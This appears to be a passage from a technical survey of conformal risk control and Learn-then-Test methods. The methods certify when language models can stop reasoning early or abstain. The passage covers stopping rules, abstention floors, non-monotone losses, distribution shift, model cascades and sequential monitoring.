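Bates and his co-authors corrected these points in a follow-up, *Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They use a 0–1 loss, put the risk limit in the binomial formula and certify the settings whose null hypothesis is rejected. They add that fractional losses need a different p-value. They also use a larger test set of 1,000 questions. At a risk limit of 10%, a consistency probe of the original kind saved 34.5% of the reasoning steps with an error rate of 9.8%. A new probe that adjusts its weights during each question saved 40.7%.

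### Giving up on hopeless questions

A model's answer can stop changing because the model has solved the problem or because it is stuck. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for each case. The system stops reasoning when confidence reaches the upper threshold, and the loss is 1 if the answer at that point is wrong. The lower threshold rises as the model uses its token budget, and the system gives up if confidence falls below it. The loss for giving up is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which the model would have had the right answer.

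Wang and colleagues set the thresholds using the upper confidence bound from RCPS, which requires the risk to be monotone. They assume monotonicity but can't verify it from a small sample. They also set the upper threshold before the lower one, which they acknowledge makes the method less rigorous. If the lower threshold stopped more solvable questions than unsolvable ones, the risk at the upper threshold could exceed its limit. The system can also choose among several confidence signals. RCPS can search over the thresholds of one signal without dividing δ, but a guarantee for the best of several signals requires dividing δ among them.

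They tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, using 40 random splits with only 50 calibration problems each. Thresholds chosen without a safety margin often let the risk exceed the limit on the test problems, while those chosen with the RCPS bound consistently kept it below. The lower threshold saved few tokens when three quarters of the questions were solvable, but many when half or more were unsolvable, because few unsolvable questions ever reached the upper threshold.

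### Comparison with a fixed token budget

An operator can save tokens by cutting off every question at the same length, so savings relative to full reasoning do not show that a learned stopping rule is worth using. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) used LTT to certify both the learned rule and the fixed cutoff under the same risk limit. They counted a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly after full reasoning but got it wrong when stopped early. This loss is 0 or 1, so the binomial p-value is exact.

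Their learned rule interrupts the model at up to 14 points, asks for a provisional answer and uses eight features, such as the confidence in that answer and whether it has changed. With at most 5% of questions lost and δ = 0.05, the average saving over 15 combinations of model and benchmark was 22.7% for the learned rule and 20.5% for the fixed budget. These averages conceal large differences between tasks, as the results for Qwen3-8B show:

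| Benchmark | Tokens saved, fixed budget | Tokens saved, learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 34.1% | 45.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice word problems) | 18.7% | 29.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 31.1% | 26.0% |

The fixed budget performed best on MMLU-Pro with all four models. Qwen3-8B gets about a quarter of these questions wrong even with full reasoning, and stopping early on those can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. A fixed budget therefore shortens every long attempt at them without adding risk. It performed badly on GPQA Diamond, where some right answers come so late that a budget long enough to include them saves little reasoning on the other questions.

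Dong and colleagues also tried a linear probe on internal activations, as in Thought Calibration, but trained it on a different target. It saved 14.1% on MATH-500, about as much as the fixed budget, and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, much less than the fixed budget. They tested only one simple probe on one model, so a better probe might save more.

An operator can also certify both options, each at δ/2, and use the one that uses less compute. This saved 23.7% on average. But with only 99 calibration questions, the stricter test reduced the saving on GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B to 7.6%, compared with 19.2% for the learned rule alone.

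The choice of statistical test mattered even more. Dong and colleagues used the exact binomial test with fixed sequence testing. When they replaced the sequence with a correction for all 101 thresholds, the learned rule's average saving fell from 22.7% to 13.8%. When they replaced the binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality, it fell to 0.9%. At a 5% limit, a rule that loses no calibration questions needs 59 questions to pass the binomial test and 600 to pass with Hoeffding's inequality. Their calibration sets had between 99 and 660 questions.

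### Moving a stopping rule to another task

Dong and colleagues then took rules certified on one benchmark and used them unchanged on another, in 44 pairings. The fixed budget and the learned rule each lost more than 5% of the questions in 18 pairings, with worst losses of 50.8% and 45.0% respectively. Nearly all the failures came from moving to a task that needs longer reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, for example, a budget calibrated on school arithmetic lost 22.6% of the competition problems. When moved to a task that needs shorter reasoning, the rules were usually safe but saved much less than they could have.

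Wang and colleagues also found that calibrating on short reasoning and testing on long caused problems, mainly for the lower threshold. Their limits held in a test that paired AIME with GPQA Diamond, but that is only one pair of benchmarks.

Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss back under 5% in all 44 pairings, even when the learned rule kept its old classifier. Recalibration takes at least 59 labelled questions. With 50 or fewer, the procedure certified nothing and fell back on full reasoning. An operator can't tell from ordinary traffic that recalibration is due, because the model never writes the right answers it loses by stopping early. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits, in which the model also reasons to the end on a sample of questions with known answers.

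## When can these methods certify a model's answers, and when do they fail?

With a stopping rule, the user still gets an answer to every question. Where wrong answers are harmful, the operator may prefer a system that abstains when its confidence is too low. CRC and LTT can both set the confidence threshold, but they limit different quantities.

### Two promises about wrong answers

Conformal risk control (CRC) can limit the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. It requires a monotone loss, and this share never increases as the confidence threshold for answering rises, because withholding an answer never adds a wrong one. The error rate among the answers given can increase as the threshold rises, so limiting it requires Learn then Test (LTT).

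Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, applied CRC to mathematics problems that a model had to solve within a fixed number of tokens. Their score is the average improbability, under the model, of the least probable tenth of the tokens in its answer. They calibrated on 300 problems with α = 0.065. CRC then allows wrong answers on up to 18 of them, since (18 + 1)/301 is 6.3%, just under α. The expected share of new problems answered wrongly is also at most 19/301.

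If the system answers only a fifth of the problems, wrong answers to 6.3% of all problems make up almost a third of the answers it gives. The result was similar on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. With a cap of about 4,000 tokens, a trained version of Qwen3-8B answered 29.3% of the problems correctly and 30.3% incorrectly. After calibration, it answered 16.7% correctly and 5.8% incorrectly. CRC's guarantee held, but about 26% of the answers shown to a user would be wrong.

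The 6.3% share of wrong answers on Omni-MATH is also an average over calibration sets, taken from 2,000 random splits. When 36 settings were each tested once, eight exceeded their limits.

Chen and Li also tried LTT, with limits of 10% to 30% on the error rate among answers. On Omni-MATH it certified a threshold in only 3 of 72 attempts, all at the 30% limit. One obstacle is that only the questions a system answers count as evidence. With ten candidate thresholds, δ = 0.10 and a limit of 10%, the test requires at least 44 answers even with no errors. A system that answers 60 of 300 calibration questions fails the test if one of the 60 answers is wrong.

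### The least that a system must withhold

Some limits are out of reach however much calibration data there is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends checking this first. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, α the limit on errors among answers given, and p the share of questions that the system answers. Wrong answers given can make up at most αp of all questions. The withheld answers make up 1 − p, and at best all of them are wrong. Therefore

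μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The right-hand side is the abstention floor. For Qwen2.5-72B on a standard test of finding names in text, μ is 0.24, so with α = 0.10 the floor is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. For the 3-billion-parameter version, μ is 0.42 and the floor is 35.6%.

A system reaches the floor only if every answer it withholds is wrong. If the confidence score is pure noise, 24% of the answers given are wrong however many the system withholds, so no threshold meets LTT's 10% limit. Answering a random 40% of the questions would still meet CRC's limit, because wrong answers would fall to 9.6% of all questions. An operator can therefore satisfy CRC by answering fewer questions, whereas LTT's limit also requires a score that separates right answers from wrong ones.

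### How often certification succeeds

Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all far weaker than the leading models of December 2026. The eight datasets covered four tasks: finding names, extracting structured data as JSON, answering factual questions and answering multiple-choice questions. With up to six confidence scores and four risk limits from 5% to 20%, this made 716 configurations.

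The paper uses LTT's fixed sequence testing, though it calls the method conformal risk control. This procedure provides a high-probability guarantee on the average loss among the answers the model gives.

With δ = 0.10, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 configurations, a bound that uses the variance of the losses certified 72, and a newer test based on betting certified 80, or 11% of the total. None of the certified configurations exceeded its limit on the test data. Of the 80, 72 were easy cases, drawn from the 88 configurations whose losses varied little. JSON extraction, with an average loss of 3%, passed without any abstention. On the other datasets, the average loss ranged from 33% to 80%, so meeting α = 0.10 meant withholding at least 26% to 78% of answers, depending on the dataset. Even at a limit of 40%, the best test certified only 28% of the name-finding configurations, 19% of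 the multiple-choice ones and 13% of the factual ones.

Agreement among ten sampled answers was the best confidence score on seven of the eight datasets. Combining scores never certified a configuration that had failed with each score alone.

### Losses that are not monotone

If the loss is not monotone, the risk under CRC can exceed its limit by a wide margin. Angelopoulos and colleagues gave a counterexample, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows how the excess depends on the number of settings.

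Suppose there are 100 unsafe settings, each wrong half the time, independently of the others, followed by one setting that always abstains. With nine calibration examples and α = 0.20, CRC picks the first setting with at most one error, because (1 + 1)/10 is 0.20. Each unsafe setting has a 10/512 chance, or about 2%, of making so few errors. There is an 86% chance that at least one of the hundred does, in which case CRC picks a setting that is wrong on half of all new questions. The expected loss is therefore 43%, more than twice the limit.

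A monotone loss rules this out because an example that causes no error at one setting causes none at any more cautious setting. The hundred settings therefore don't provide a hundred separate chances for an unsafe one to pass by luck. More data also helps, since with 99 calibration examples an unsafe setting would pass less than once in a billion times.

Aldirawi and colleagues prove that for any bounded loss, with m settings and n examples, the expected loss exceeds α by at most an amount of order √(log m / n), provided the last setting is safe on average. They also prove that this order is the best possible for CRC's rule. For 100 settings, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.8 with 10,000. An operator can subtract this bound from α beforehand to keep the expected loss within α, but that margin is nearly as large as the one LTT needs with Hoeffding's inequality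 and a Bonferroni correction, and LTT gives a stronger guarantee.

Angelopoulos has since found a fix that can be much less conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, measured by β, the average increase in the loss on an example when the rule for choosing the setting is applied without that example. If the rule would keep the risk at α − β using all n + 1 examples, it keeps the risk at α using the n that the user has. For a monotone loss, CRC's rule has β = 0, which recovers the original theorem. In the counterexample, leaving out one example can move the choice to an unrelated setting, so β is large.

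The theorem lets a CRC-style rule limit the error rate among the answers the model gives. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and α for an abstention. Its average is at most α exactly when the fraction of given answers that are wrong is at most α. This loss is not monotone, because withholding a right answer raises it from 0 to α.

Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. Uncorrected CRC was slightly below 90% accurate, corrected CRC was slightly above, and LTT was much more conservative. He estimated β as 0.006 by resampling the calibration data, but he has no proof that this estimate is large enough. The theorem is exact when β is known, but the experiment's procedure has no complete finite-sample guarantee.

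### When the questions change

Calibration on one kind of question gives little assurance about another, as the failed transfers of stopping rules showed. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset to keep the average loss below 10%, then used them unchanged on a different dataset. The average loss exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs, and the other two withheld nearly every answer. When no answers were withheld, the average loss on the new datasets was at least 40%, so any method that met the limit would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers.

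If only the mix of questions changes after calibration, weighting the calibration questions can correct for it. Suppose half of them are easy, with a 2% error rate, and half are hard, with a 14% error rate, for an average of 8%. If 80% of the questions in use are hard, the error rate rises to 11.6%. Giving each hard calibration question a weight of 1.6 and each easy one a weight of 0.4 also yields 11.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that CRC keeps its guarantee with such weights. The calculation includes the new question with its own weight and the worst possible loss, so a kind of question that was rare in calibration moves the system towards its most cautious setting. The operator must either know the weights or estimate them from unlabelled questions and lose the exact guarantee. Weights based only on the questions can't correct for a change in what counts as a right answer.

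For arbitrary changes in distribution, the CRC paper has a bound based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. The expected loss is at most α plus B times the sum of the distances between each calibration example and the new one. For a loss of 0 or 1, 300 examples at a distance of 0.01 each add 3 to the bound, which makes it useless because the loss can't exceed 1. Chen and Li show that if all calibration examples come from one source, the excess over α is at most a single distance, here 0.01. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2024) lets the user give more weight to the most relevant calibration examples, and builds on a bound that uses a weighted average of the distances instead of their sum.

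These distances are hard to measure without labelled examples of the new questions, and an operator who has such examples can recalibrate instead. When Chen and Li applied thresholds from another mathematics dataset to Omni-MATH, their 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to 9.8% of the problems at the lower token cap, against a target of 6.5%. Recalibrating on 300 Omni-MATH problems lowered this to 3.7%. They estimate that generating the 300 solutions cost about a dollar, but the problems came with reference answers, and trustworthy labels for open-ended questions would cost far more.

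Another remedy is to adjust the threshold as results come in. Kotte tried this with adaptive conformal inference, a method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès that aims for the right error rate in the long run. When questions drifted over time, the method reduced the number of configurations with violations from 15 of 25 to one. It did no better than a fixed threshold when the questions moved from one dataset to another, at any of seven step sizes. However, the printed update rule lowers the threshold after errors and raises it after right answers, which is backwards for a system that answers when confidence is above the threshold. If the experiments used the rule as printed, these results are weak evidence about adaptive methods.

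Kotte also argues that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change if it gets feedback only on the answers it gives. A monitor that also got feedback on withheld answers stayed within the limit in all 16 runs. On datasets where the limit was attainable, it answered 65% to 97% of the inputs. This monitor requires someone to check the withheld answers too, and because feedback arrives after each decision, a sudden change can still cause errors before the monitor adjusts.

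### Averages and individual questions

Even if the questions don't change, the average error rate can be low while the rate for one group of questions is dangerously high. Suppose that 95% of a medical system's questions are routine, with a 2% error rate, and 5% concern drug interactions, with a 60% error rate. The overall rate is 4.9%, so the system meets a 5% limit even though most of its answers about drug interactions are wrong.

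Conformal risk control can enforce several limits at once by computing a setting for each and using the most cautious. Applied to groups of questions, this protects every group, but each group needs its own calibration examples. At α = 0.05, a group with fewer than 19 examples can't meet its limit even if it has no errors, because 1/(n + 1) is above 0.05, where n is the number of examples. A single question is a group with no calibration examples, so any statement about it must rely on assumptions about its similarity to other questions. The topic-specific factuality guarantees of Cherian and colleagues fall between guarantees for separately calibrated groups and guarantees for single questions.

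Angelopoulos used stability to handle groups that overlap. With 1,000 examples, he corrected predictions of criminal reoffending so that their average bias was close to zero for three racial groups and both sexes at once. This result also concerns averages, so overestimates for some members of a group can cancel underestimates for others.

### Chains of models

To save money, an operator can send each question to a cheap model first and pass it to a more expensive one only if confidence is low. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, divide a limit on wrong answers among the models in such a chain. If a model accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the share of all questions answered wrongly. These contributions add up to the chain's total because at most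 one model accepts each question. Error rates among accepted answers can't be added because they have different denominators.

The method sets the thresholds on one part of the data and checks each model's contribution on another. If any model exceeds its share, the operator learns which one, and the system switches to a fallback fixed in advance. The guarantee holds in expectation, like CRC's.

In tests with three models on three benchmarks, every model passed at an overall limit of 45%, which is very loose. Compared with one calibration for the whole chain, wrong accepted answers fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points, and on one benchmark the cost fell by 30%. The guarantee leaves out questions on which no model was confident enough. The system answers these with its most confident answer, but a wrong answer counts as no loss, so the total share of wrong answers can exceed the limit.

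### Repeated decisions

An operator who collects new labelled examples will want to recalibrate as they arrive. The high-probability guarantee of RCPS covers only one calibration, so recalibrating after every example gives the guarantee many chances to fail. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) enlarges the safety margin so that the guarantee holds at all calibration sizes at once. As with RCPS, the bound has to hold at only one setting, and the examples must be independent draws from one source.

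That assumption fails when the model keeps changing. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that retrains its model every week and requires that at most 5% of released answers violate a set of automatic checks. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, their method keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when an answer above the threshold passes the checks and falls when one fails. If the threshold is unsafe, the score does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The operator can therefore look at the score after every answer. The system uses the lowest threshold whose score has passed a bar, which is set higher than 1/δ because the method tests 15 thresholds.

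This was the only one of ten methods that always stayed valid without withholding every answer, both in five live runs with models that were being retrained and in hundreds of simulated streams. The checks must cover withheld answers as well as released ones. The method is useful only if the check results arrive after release, because an operator who has them earlier can withhold every answer that fails.

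With a 5% limit on the error rate and δ = 0.10, the printed formulas require about 2,000 passing answers in a row before the first threshold qualifies. A single binomial test with a Bonferroni correction for 15 thresholds would need 98. The proof assumes that the safe thresholds move only slowly as the model changes. Its bound on the error rate exceeds 5% by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers released, so the guarantee is weakest just after the system starts to answer.
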